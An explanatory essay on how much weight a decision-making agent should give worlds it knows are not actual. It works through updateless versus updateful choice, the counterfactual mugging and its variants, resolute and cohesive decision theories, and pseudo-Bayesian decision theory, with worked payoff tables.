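# How much weight to give outcomes in worlds that are not actual

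## What it means to give weight to a world that is not actual

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know which of several situations it is in. In the standard method, the agent takes each option, multiplies how likely it thinks each situation is by how good the option would be in that situation, and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. When the agent learns something, it drops the situations that the new information rules out.

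In most of life, people ignore situations they know did not come about. In some cases, though, an agent that ignores them does worse, judged from before it learned what happened, than an agent that keeps counting them. Decision theorists disagree about how to respond to these cases. Some hold that situations the agent has ruled out should still affect its choices, which raises the question of how much weight to give them.

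### One coin toss

Suppose an agent will see how a fair coin lands. A *world* is a complete way things could be, including everything the agent cares about. In the coarsest description, there are two worlds here, one with heads and one with tails, and the *actual world* is the one the agent is in. Before the toss, the agent gives each world a weight of 0.5. These weights are its *prior*, which is how an agent weights worlds before seeing a given piece of evidence.

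The coin lands tails and the agent sees it. *Updating* on this takes two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The agent sets to zero the weight of every world the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. With two worlds, tails goes from 0.5 to 1. If the agent had split the tails world into a rainy one at 0.1 and a dry one at 0.4, seeing tails would raise these to 0.2 and 0.8. The dry world would still have four times the weight of the rainy one, as it should, because the coin is no evidence about the weather. The heads world is now a *counterfactual world*, one that the agent once treated as possible and now knows is not actual.

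Suppose the agent must call "heads" or "tails" after looking at the coin, and wins $10 for a correct call. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*). There are four policies here: always call heads, always call tails, call what you see, and call the opposite. In *updateful choice*, the agent looks, updates, and picks the act that is best by the remaining weights. In *updateless choice*, it finds the policy that is best by the prior, then does whatever that policy assigns to what it sees. Both methods lead to the same call in this game. By the prior, calling what you see is worth $10 and no other policy is worth more than $5; after tails, calling tails wins $10 and calling heads wins nothing.

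### The weighting rule

Written generally, updateless choice means choosing the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_w c(w)\,u(w,\pi)$$

where c(w) is the weight of world w and u(w, π) is the value of what happens in w if the agent follows π. For this to make sense, w has to leave the agent's own conduct open. "The heads world" stands for everything the toss settles, and the policy fills in the rest.

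Some authors instead use complete worlds and let their weights depend on the policy. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, multiplies the agent's initial credence (degree of belief) in each world, given a whole strategy, by that world's utility, then adds up the products. He calls the total "committal expected utility" because the strategy that maximises it picks out the acts to which the agent would have bound itself at the start, had it been able to. The "initial" credences could be the agent's literal first ones, or the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every possible input-output mapping before any input arrives, keeps the best mapping, and from then on just looks up the output.

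Updating usually gives the same answer as choosing a policy because what happens in each world usually depends only on what the agent does on the observation it makes in that world. The sum then splits into separate parts, one for each observation, and the agent can maximise each part alone. The heads world does not appear in the part for tails, so setting its weight to zero does not affect that part. Rescaling multiplies everything in the part by the same number, which does not change which act is best. Zeroing and rescaling is therefore a shorter way to find the act that the best policy prescribes.

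Wei Dai, who proposed the theory that McAllister describes, gives an example of this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored by a logarithmic rule. The agent never updates explicitly. It looks for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would state the same probabilities.

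The shortcut fails when a world's value depends on what the agent would do after an observation it does not make in that world.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes exactly this sort of case. Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking the agent for the $100.

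Authors differ on which coin result leads Omega to ask for money (Dai uses heads), which makes the literature needlessly confusing. Below, Omega always asks for $100 after tails and might pay $10,000 after heads.

Only conduct after tails matters, so there are two policies to compare. Let value be simply money.

| Policy | Heads world | Tails world | Worth by the prior | Worth after seeing tails |
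|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Once the agent has seen tails and updated, the heads world has weight zero and paying is worth −$100. The updateless agent therefore pays and the updateful agent refuses, though neither has made an arithmetic error. People disagree about which agent is right. The LessWrong wiki entry on the case records agreement only that an agent able to commit itself before the toss should do so.

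It takes two changes to get an agent from refusing to paying in the mugging. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define an updateful theory as one that selects a decision and conditions on the agent's observations, and an updateless theory as one that selects a decision rule and does not condition on them. They note that selecting a rule while still conditioning does not have the desired effect. An agent that compares whole policies after setting the probability of heads to zero still gets −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Keeping that probability at 0.5 is not enough either if the agent counts only what the act of handing over the money causes. The act costs $100 in a world of weight 0.5 and gains nothing in either world, so paying is worth −$50.

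Omega is contrived, but the same structure occurs in ordinary secret-keeping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it. Bob, who is very good at predicting how she plays, then states how probable he thinks it is that her card is high, and the more confident he is, the more she loses. If her card is low, showing it is clearly her best move. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. To keep the secret when her card is high, she also has to hide it when it is low, and so lose more in the low-card world than she would by showing it.

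### Four kinds of world that are not one's own

In Nesov's case, observation excludes the heads world. The coin could have landed heads, but the agent saw that it had not.

A world can also be ruled out by logic. In *counterlogical mugging*, a variant described on the LessWrong wiki, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, with an even digit for tails and an odd one for heads. An agent that has not calculated the digit might reasonably give each parity a weight of 0.5. But if the digit is even, the odd world was never possible, because a full description of it contains a contradiction. One can still write down c(w) for such a world, but it is much less clear what u(w, π) should be, because that requires an account of what would happen if arithmetic were different.

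Other non-actual worlds are those that would have followed from a different act. If an agent pays Omega, one such world is the one with the same toss in which it refused. Every decision involves worlds like this, because comparing options means comparing the worlds that would follow from them. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes action counterfactuals, which concern the consequences of acting differently, from observation counterfactuals, which concern what the world would be like if the agent had seen something else. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, so someone has to construct what "would happen" under the others, and it is not obvious how. The long dispute between evidential decision theory (judge an act by what it is evidence for) and causal decision theory (judge it only by what it brings about) is about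 how to do this.

The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is mostly separate from the dispute over whether an agent should still give weight to worlds its observations have ruled out. Updateless agents do, and updateful agents don't. MacDermott and colleagues combine each of these approaches with the evidential view, the causal view, and a "functional" view on which the agent chooses for every copy of its decision procedure at once, which gives six theories. In one of their test cases, there are two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million if a predictor with a 99% record predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. When agents see the million, those following any of the three updateful theories take both boxes, while those following any of the three updateless theories leave the $1,000 behind.

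Finally, there are worlds that exist elsewhere according to some theory. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own *branch*. If Omega's coin were a quantum coin, an agent that saw tails would have learned which branch it was in, and somebody in the heads branch would either have got $10,000 or not. Dai goes much further and suggests that the default setting for decision theory be a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists physically.

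In a postscript to his case, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming *measure* of the quantum worlds, where a measure assigns weights to worlds, so that the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to a real beneficiary in another branch. The stipulation matters because one world can belong to two of these kinds. On the many-worlds interpretation, the heads branch of a quantum coin exists, but the agent has also observed that they are not in it. Someone who would pay over a quantum coin may therefore have no reason to pay over Nesov's.

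### Caring less, valuing differently, and thinking unlikely

One natural explanation for the agent's refusal is that it cares less about the heads world than about the tails world. This could mean either of two things under the weighting rule.

Giving less weight to a world that is not actual could mean assigning it a smaller c(w), the *caring weight* by which the agent multiplies the value of what happens in that world. A smaller c(w) shrinks the good and bad outcomes there by the same factor. Moderate shrinking does not change what the agent should do in the mugging, because paying beats refusing whenever c(heads) × 10,000 exceeds c(tails) × 100, which means whenever heads gets more than a hundredth of the weight of tails. An agent that cares fifty times less about the heads world than the tails world should still pay, but one that cares two hundred times less should not.

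The difference could also come from u. The agent might value $10,000 in the heads world at only $50, yet mind a broken leg there as much as it would anywhere. No single weight can reproduce that pattern, because a weight scales the money and the leg together. But if the agent marks down everything in the heads world by the same factor, we cannot tell from its choices between policies whether the markdown belongs to c or to u. Only the product of c and u enters the sum, and halving one while doubling the other leaves the product unchanged.

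Some preferences fit neither description. Dai notes that a weight and a separate utility for each world are enough only if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others. An agent might want a certain manuscript to survive in at least one world and have no interest in a second copy. The value of a surviving copy here then depends on whether there is one elsewhere, so the agent needs a single utility function over the whole list of worlds.

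Thinking a world unlikely is also different from giving it little weight. An agent that has seen tails can be certain of tails and still give heads a weight of 0.5 when it ranks policies. This involves no confusion about the facts. Suppose that after the toss, a bookmaker offers the agent a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if the coin landed heads. The policy of buying after tails loses $1 in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world, where the agent never sees tails. So the updateless agent turns the ticket down, as would anyone else who had seen the coin. The weight it gives heads affects what it does after tails only when that choice makes a difference to the heads world. Meacham similarly observes that in his own theory, initial credences rank the strategies, but each strategy takes the agent's current credences as an input, so what the agent has learned still affects what it does.

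Belief and care are harder to separate before any evidence comes in. An agent that gives heads a weight of 0.05 might think the coin is biased against heads, or it might think the coin is fair but care little about what happens if it lands heads. Some would not distinguish belief from care here. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) includes a reading of probability on which a probability is just how much the agent cares about a world. Anyone who does distinguish them can tell the two agents apart by letting them toss the coin a few hundred times. If about half the tosses come up heads, the agent that suspected a bias should raise its weight on heads, while the agent that cared little about heads has no reason to change its weight.

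## Whether worlds ruled out by observation should keep their weight

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that keeps its prior weights pays $100 for the sake of a world it knows is not actual. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, but costs $100 once the coin has landed tails. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which one should guide an agent that has already seen the coin.

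### The contract the agent would have signed

The usual argument for paying is that if Omega had explained the arrangement before the toss, the agent would gladly have bound itself to pay after tails, so it should pay now. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov describes one way an agent could bind itself, which is to contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Refusing then costs more than paying.

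Chris Leong, who has argued about the case on LessWrong, replies that the agent signed no such contract and had never heard of Omega's arrangement. Anyone who thinks the agent should act as if it had signed needs to explain why.

Leong contrasts the mugging with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take an open box holding $1,000. An agent that takes only the closed box, as though committed to doing so, finds that it was in effect committed all along, and gets the million. In the mugging, once the coin has landed tails, an agent is better off having been uncommitted, and one that refuses to pay finds that it was uncommitted. People who take one box often say that a rational agent should do whatever wins, whether or not this fits some approved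 way of reasoning. Leong points out that a refuser can say this too, since refusing leaves the agent $100 richer than paying.

A defender of paying will answer that payers do better on average. Leong considers this circular, because the average includes the heads world and the two sides disagree about whether that world should count.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who debated the point with Leong, answers that we should judge a method of choice by what we can expect from it when we adopt it. People study decision theory ahead of time, to guide choices they will make later. Someone doing this today does not know how Omega's coin will land, and paying has the better average across both results, so they can favor paying without any special concern for a world they have ruled out. Demski thinks the circular approach is to ask which method does best in each situation by the standards an agent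 will hold in that situation, because every agent would then endorse the method it started with. An evidential agent would conclude that it should stay evidential, and a causal agent that it should stay causal.

Demski also sees something wrong with changing one's mind on seeing tails. It is sensible to set out for a shop and turn back on hearing that it is closed, but it would be strange to do so after thinking that one should go *even if it is closed*. An updateful agent does something like this in the mugging. Before the toss, it wants its later self to pay if the coin lands tails, but when it learns that the coin has landed tails, it decides against paying.

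Leong accepts that an agent thinking about future muggings should resolve to pay in them, so the disagreement is only about an agent that meets Omega without ever having thought about such cases. Demski doubts that such agents exist. Evolution, upbringing or a designer has shaped how every agent chooses, and Demski sees no difference in principle between that shaping and the agent's own thinking ahead. But Demski makes a large concession, that an agent with no chance to learn anything beforehand could reasonably do anything in a single mugging. The argument gives an agent good reason to become a payer before Omega tosses the coin, but if the coin has already landed tails, becoming one earns the agent nothing in the world it is in.

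The small sum may also make paying look more attractive than it should. In Leong's version, Omega wants to cut off the agent's hand, and would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed heads. If a life is worth more than a hand, agreeing still has the higher expected value under the prior, and Demski thinks it is a good deal. Many people who would pay $100 would probably refuse to give up a hand.

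Even if Leong is probably right, the chance that he is wrong can be a reason to pay. If the probability that the prior average is the correct guide is *p*, paying is worth 4,950*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* is above about 2%. Leong mentions that a 1-in-50 chance of being wrong is enough, but sets the point aside because it is about how to act when unsure of the answer. The calculation also depends on dollars being comparable across two rival theories of choice, which is open to question.

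### Plans an agent will not carry out

Demski's complaint about changing one's mind leads to another argument for paying, based on stability. An updateful agent that could rewrite itself would, before any toss, turn itself into an agent that pays. A theory of rational choice seems defective if its followers would use it to justify abandoning it.

Meacham makes this precise, building on work by Brian Skyrms. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem. A decision rule is *self-recommending* from an agent's standpoint if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. Meacham considers only agents that update normally, keep the same values, and expect to follow their rule, because he does not expect a rule to be self-recommending from every standpoint. An agent that expects to forget how a coin landed, or to end up valuing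 only money, has an obvious reason to wish its later self would follow some other rule.

Even for these agents, the evidential and causal theories can both fail to be self-recommending. The evidential theory fails in the case with two transparent boxes described earlier. Its followers usually find no million, so before looking they would rank leaving the $1,000 behind above their own strategy. For the causal theory, Meacham uses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers all of them to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. A single piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one. She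 accepts every piece and ends up nine units worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

Arntzenius and his colleagues do not blame Eve's decision theory, because if she could bind herself, she would settle on some finite number of pieces and be fine. Meacham generalizes their response into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. The principle would also excuse a theory whose followers refuse Omega.

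He rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has extra acts available and so faces a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem would not help Eve in this one. Meacham accepts the weaker claim that a bad result would not count against any particular decision rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid it, including Meacham's own, described earlier, on which the agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start. The 2010 version of his paper calls this *cohesive decision theory*.

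A refuser can also answer the stability argument by adopting *sophisticated choice*. A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts what it will prefer at each later decision, rules out any plan it would abandon, and picks the best plan left. Suppose Omega explains the mugging before the toss. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse after tails, so it doesn't count "pay after tails" as an available plan. It expects $0 overall, and refuses if the coin lands tails. This is dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent never makes a plan and then fails to follow it.

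This answers the charge of inconsistency, but before the toss a sophisticated agent would still prefer to be one that pays after tails. It would give up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay, while an agent that was going to pay anyway would give nothing. So a sophisticated agent can be dynamically consistent even though its rule is not self-recommending. Someone who accepts the Binding Principle will call this bad luck, and someone who agrees with Meacham will count it against the rule.

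The main alternative to sophisticated choice is *resolute choice*, in which an agent follows a plan because it adopted that plan, even when it would otherwise prefer to do something else. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended versions of this idea. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) reports Gauthier's view that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than choose the act that maximises one's utility. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Derek Parfit's objection that it is not always rational to act on a disposition, even if it was rational to acquire it. Applied to the mugging, the objection is that an agent might have excellent reason to become someone who pays, yet have no reason to pay after seeing tails.

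McClennen tries to give the later self its own reason to follow the plan. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it, because planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* similarly ties the later self's incentive to cases where resoluteness gives the best result for the earlier and later selves together. This works well for someone who decides to save for old age and is later glad to have the money, but it is much less clear that it works for the mugging. After tails, the later self gets nothing back for its $100 unless it already gives weight to the heads world, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Bermúdez (2010) makes the more general point that the agent has to act from a different standpoint than the one from which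 resolute choice seems compelling.

A simpler obstacle is also that Nesov's agent learned of the arrangement after the toss, so it has no earlier plan to be resolute about. Cohesive decision theory avoids this obstacle because, as Meacham stresses, its followers need no willpower, foresight or prior commitment. They only have to work out which strategy was best by their initial credences and do what that strategy prescribes for their present situation.

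Several people asked Meacham why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its *initial* credences when it has better ones now. He replies that the complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objector has assumed that standard theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable. Meacham would decide between the theories by seeing which gives the intuitively right answers. By this test, the cohesive theory has some awkward results of its own. It implies that an alcoholic who expects to give in and drink should still go to the bar, because the strategy of going and not drinking ranks highest. Intuitions about the mugging are divided, so the test does not settle whether to pay there.

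### When payers do better on both sides

Leong's complaint about averages does not apply to the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, in which agents who pay end up richer however the coin lands. Leong and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, came up with the case independently. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 either way. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

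| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Agents that always pay get $9,900 and agents that never pay get nothing, whichever world turns out to be actual.

The agent may have a selfish reason to pay, so the case for paying need not depend on caring about the world it is not in. Suppose it knows that it reasons the same way after heads as after tails. If it pays after heads, it can infer that it would have paid after tails, and therefore that Omega will give it $10,000 in the actual world. This is much like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The same agent can consistently refuse in the ordinary mugging, because paying there is no evidence that it will receive money in the actual world.

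When a critic raised this with Leong, Leong conceded the point and suggested a fix. Omega could ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that an agent could reason consistently and still give different answers. As it stands, the fix seems weak, because someone who hands over $100 to get $10,000 will very likely hand over $200 too, so the two choices remain closely correlated.

The case is cleaner if the choices really are independent. After heads, paying then costs the agent $100 and doesn't affect whether it gets the $10,000, which depends on what it would have done after tails. The same holds after tails. An updateful agent therefore refuses on both sides and gets $0. It and its counterpart are like the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other but both do badly as a result. Game theorists generally accept this outcome for two people with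 separate aims. It is harder to accept for one agent with one set of aims, which can see that refusing on both sides leaves it poorer than paying on both sides would, however the coin lands.

So the version with independent choices counts against an agent that considers only worlds consistent with what it has seen. It favours choosing a policy over choosing each act separately. But, as Leong agrees, it does not show that anyone should pay in the one-sided mugging, because someone who refuses in that case is better off if the coin lands tails.

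Leong later revised the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega now asks for $1. Before approaching the agent, Omega predicts what the agent would do had the coin landed the other way and seals the prediction in an envelope. If the prediction is "refuse", Omega does $1 million of damage to the agent. Leong is challenging the assumption that an agent stops caring about worlds in which its observations went differently. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant finds this assumption in every argument he knows for maximising expected utility.

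One commenter refused to pay even the dollar, arguing that any punishment would have to go through a hypothetical self who does not exist. Another replied that the prediction is written on a piece of paper in the actual world. The commenter has just announced that they would refuse, so that is the prediction on the paper, and Omega inflicts the damage. This seems right, but it also means that a person who cares only about the actual world has a reason to pay, provided they see that their choice is evidence of what was predicted.

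### Betting on the coin beforehand

A reply to Leong tries to get the same result from the ordinary mugging by adding a side bet. Suppose a payer and a refuser can each bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. The refuser bets *X* dollars on heads, and so ends up with *X* after heads and −*X* after tails. The payer bets *X* − 5,050 on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails. Its results are

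$$\text{heads: } 10{,}000 + (X - 5{,}050) = X + 4{,}950$$

$$\text{tails: } -100 - (X - 5{,}050) = -X + 4{,}950$$

The payer is $4,950 ahead whichever way the coin lands. An even bet adds to one side what it takes from the other, so the refuser's two results always sum to zero and the payer's to $9,900. The payer therefore does better than the refuser on at least one side, however they bet.

The $4,950 is the prior expected value of paying, and the bet guarantees it. Leong objects that Nesov's agent did not know about the mugging before the toss. If it had known enough to place this bet, it could have committed to paying instead.

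The bet also doesn't remove the temptation to refuse. Suppose *X* = 0, so that the payer has bet $5,050 on tails. The coin lands tails, the payer collects its winnings, and Omega asks for $100. Refusing would leave the payer with $5,050, while paying would leave it with $4,950. The heads world, where a refuser holding this bet would have lost $5,050, is still ruled out, as it was without the bet. The side bet therefore appeals to somebody choosing a policy before the toss, who already had good reason to favour paying.

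### The agent might be the prediction

Another argument does not require the agent to give weight to any world it has ruled out. To find out what the agent would do after tails, Omega might simulate it being told that the coin landed tails. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated agent has the same evidence as the real one, so an agent facing Omega cannot be sure which it is. If it is the simulation, the coin has really landed heads, and its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000.

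Let *s* be the probability the agent gives to being the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money as its own. Paying is worth

$$10{,}000s - 100(1 - s)$$

which is positive whenever *s* is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. A slight suspicion is therefore enough.

The possibility of being a simulation gives an ordinary updateful agent a reason to pay, but it changes the thought experiment. Nesov's Omega never lies, and here it tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. The reason also disappears if Omega makes its predictions without simulating the agent in detail, perhaps by studying how it reasons. And a simulated agent that cares only about itself would have no reason to pay so that the real agent gets $10,000.

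Even where the argument works, it can favor a different choice from the one the prior favors. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and would pay only $100 after heads. Under the prior, paying loses 50 cents on average, so an updateless agent refuses. Now suppose Omega runs two simulations of the agent after heads, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the first simulation, the second, or the real agent after tails. It then gives probability 2/3 to being a simulation, and paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101, a gain of $33. An agent might well pay Omega because it suspects that it is a simulation, but that doesn't mean it keeps its prior weights.

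### A theorem about which theory performs best

Both sides say that their agents do better, but they mean different things by "better". In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He defines it by considering a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow some decision theory *d*, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E(U(*d*)), the average utility that people would have if they all followed it.

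Sjölander also introduces *personal decision theory* (PDT), whose followers each choose the act they believe would bring *them* the most utility. On Sjölander's definition, followers of causal decision theory instead choose the act that would be best on average for their population. Suppose that smoking suits 70% of people and not smoking suits the other 30%, and that people get utility 1 from whichever suits them and 0 from the other. If everyone knows these figures and follows causal decision theory, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7. If everyone knows which option suits them and follows PDT, the average is 1.

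Sjölander proves that no decision theory scores higher than PDT, given two assumptions. The first is that the agents' beliefs are correct, so that a PDT agent knows exactly what utility each act would bring it. The second is that a person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

Although PDT agents make full use of what they know about their own situation, the theorem does not support refusing Omega, because its second assumption rules out cases with predictors like Omega. Sjölander says that the theorem does not apply to Newcomb's problem, where a person's decision theory can influence the prediction and so the money in the box. Which theory scores best there depends on how much adopting it shifts the prediction. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1 million in the other, taking only the second box scores higher if adopting a theory that recommends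 it raises the chance of the $1 million by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The mugging violates the assumption in much the same way, though Sjölander does not discuss it. After heads, the agent does nothing, yet its payment from Omega depends on what sort of agent it is. A PDT agent that has seen tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. A population of such agents would average $0, while a population of payers would average $4,950, so the payers have the better theory by Sjölander's measure.

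A refuser has no reason to be persuaded by this, because the measure already assumes the prior standpoint. It averages over everyone, including people whose coins landed heads, and the policy-maker picks a theory before knowing whose coin landed which way. This makes sense for a policy-maker, because in a large population both groups actually exist and the heads group's money is real. But a single agent that has seen its coin land tails has no heads group to consider.

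### A one-in-a-thousand result

All these arguments are easier to accept when the agent loses only $100. In *SUDT* (short for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory"), Benja Fallenstein gives a version of the mugging in which the agent would have to accept the end of humanity.

Omega has tossed a biased coin that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing on its rare side, and it landed on that side. Omega now lets the agent choose between "save" and "destroy". If the agent chooses "save", Omega will create a Friendly AI, which brings about a very good future. If the agent chooses "destroy", Omega will destroy the world. Before the toss, Omega predicted what the agent would choose after the rare result. If the coin had landed on its common side, Omega would have destroyed the world if it had predicted "save", and created the Friendly AI if it had predicted "destroy".

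| Choice after the rare result | Rare side (1 in 1,000) | Common side (999 in 1,000) | Chance of the good future by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Good future | Humanity destroyed | 0.1% |
| Destroy | Humanity destroyed | Good future | 99.9% |

The updateless agent chooses "destroy", knowing that the coin has landed on its rare side and that everyone will die as a result. Fallenstein thinks this is the right choice.

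Part of Fallenstein's defence resembles the simulation argument, but does not need Omega to run a simulation. Suppose that the coin landed on its common side, and that nobody ever consciously experiences the rare result. The agent's way of choosing still exists as a mathematical object, a computation with a definite output for the input "the coin landed on its rare side". Omega's prediction depends on that output, so the output affects what happens in the real world. Fallenstein concludes that an agent told of the rare result should not ignore the common one. Even if one accepts this, an agent that is sure it is consciously experiencing the rare result can still say that, in its world, the output of its computation leads to everyone's death.

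A commenter objected that the conclusion depends on what the agent values. An agent that cares only about how good or bad the future is in the world it inhabits will choose "save" on learning of the rare result. Fallenstein agrees that an agent with those values should do so, since decision theory takes an agent's values as given, but doubts that people really have them. Fallenstein imagined being a version of oneself that was never conscious but could still influence the real world, and still cared about that world. Fallenstein also notes that indifference to other worlds gives the same answers as updating only in some cases. If a choice determines whether the agent will exist at all, the indifferent agent must assign a fixed value to worlds without it, and that value, which has no counterpart in updating, affects what it does.

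Wei Dai was less confident than Fallenstein that updateless decision theory handles these cases correctly. Each copy of an updateless agent cares equally about both copies, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself. Dai suspected that the same kind of selfishness lies behind the intuition that the agent should choose "save", and thought it hard to argue that the updateless answer must be right until we understand whether selfishness is a mistake. But choosing "save" need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Someone could choose it without considering their own survival, because the people who will die if they choose "destroy" are the ones who actually exist.

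## Giving less weight to worlds one is not in

An agent that refuses to pay Omega after tails might not care what happens in the heads world. Fallenstein defends the updateless answer, but built a decision theory from this idea. On this reading, updating means becoming indifferent to worlds where one does not exist as a conscious observer. The agent keeps its prior weights for those worlds but stops counting what happens in them.

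### Updating as indifference

Fallenstein calls the theory *pseudo-Bayesian decision theory*. The agent takes a policy π and goes through the possible worlds one at a time. For each, it asks whether it would consciously have its present observation in that world if it followed π. If so, the world counts at its usual value. If not, the world counts as zero, however well or badly things go there. The agent then adds up the results by its prior weights, and picks the policy that maximises

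$$\sum_w c(w)\,m(w,\pi)\,u(w,\pi)$$

where m(w, π) is 1 if the agent has the observation in w and 0 if it doesn't.

Ordinary updating takes the same sum and divides it by the total weight of the worlds that contain the observation. In the mugging, the agent sees tails in the tails world whatever its policy, and never in the heads world, so the divisor is 0.5 for both policies. Paying scores −$50 under the pseudo-Bayesian rule and −$100 after updating, while refusing scores zero under both. The two rules always favor the same policy when the divisor doesn't depend on the policy, so nobody could then tell from an agent's choices whether it had updated or stopped caring about worlds it is not in. A contributor to the discussion of *EDT with updating double counts* (EDT is evidential decision theory) similarly notes that excluding worlds where one doesn't exist changes nothing in normal situations,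 but determines whether one acts updatelessly in odd ones.

The agent ignores more than "worlds where one doesn't exist". *SUDT* includes a case by the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing on its rare side. After the rare result, Omega asks everyone to name the side. After the common result, it asks one person, chosen at random. Humanity survives only if everyone Omega asks names the right side. Going by the prior, they should all plan to answer "common", which saves humanity 99.9% of the time.

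But being asked is strong evidence of the rare result, because after the common result, any given person would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked. The odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "rare". If everyone who is asked reasons this way, they all answer "rare", and humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving. A pseudo-Bayesian agent makes the same mistake because it gives no value to the worlds in which Omega never asks it, even though it is alive in those worlds and wants humanity to survive in them.

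An updater may be able to avoid this problem. A commenter on *SUDT*, discussing a variant with a million copies of one person, objected that no copy makes the decision alone. If each copy counts only a millionth of the result as its own doing, this cancels the million-to-one evidence from being asked, and "common" is again the better choice. This works for joint decisions but not for the one-person mugging.

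### When the choice affects who is there to choose

Fallenstein's main objection uses a case where the agent's policy affects whether it makes the observation. Omega wakes the agent from a long suspension in 2100 and hands it a button that harms the agent if pressed and does nothing else. (Fallenstein made the harm severe, but later agreed that losing a dollar would work as well.) Omega explains that it hands over the button if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that the agent would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that the agent wouldn't. Otherwise, the agent would have woken up without a button.

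Suppose the two futures are equally likely, Omega's predictions are 99% reliable, a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing reduces value by 1.

| World | Prior | Policy: press | Policy: don't press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourished, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | Button, 999,999 | No button, 1,000,000 |
| Humanity flourished, Omega errs | 0.005 | No button, 1,000,000 | Button, 1,000,000 |
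| Humanity died out, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, Omega errs | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

An updateless agent counts all four rows. Pressing is worth 499,999.5 and not pressing is worth 500,000, so it does not press. An agent that updates counts only the rows with a button and rescales their probabilities. Pressing makes it 99% sure that humanity flourished, so pressing is worth 989,999. Not pressing is worth only 10,000, so this agent presses. The pseudo-Bayesian agent counts the same rows without rescaling, which halves both values, so it also presses.

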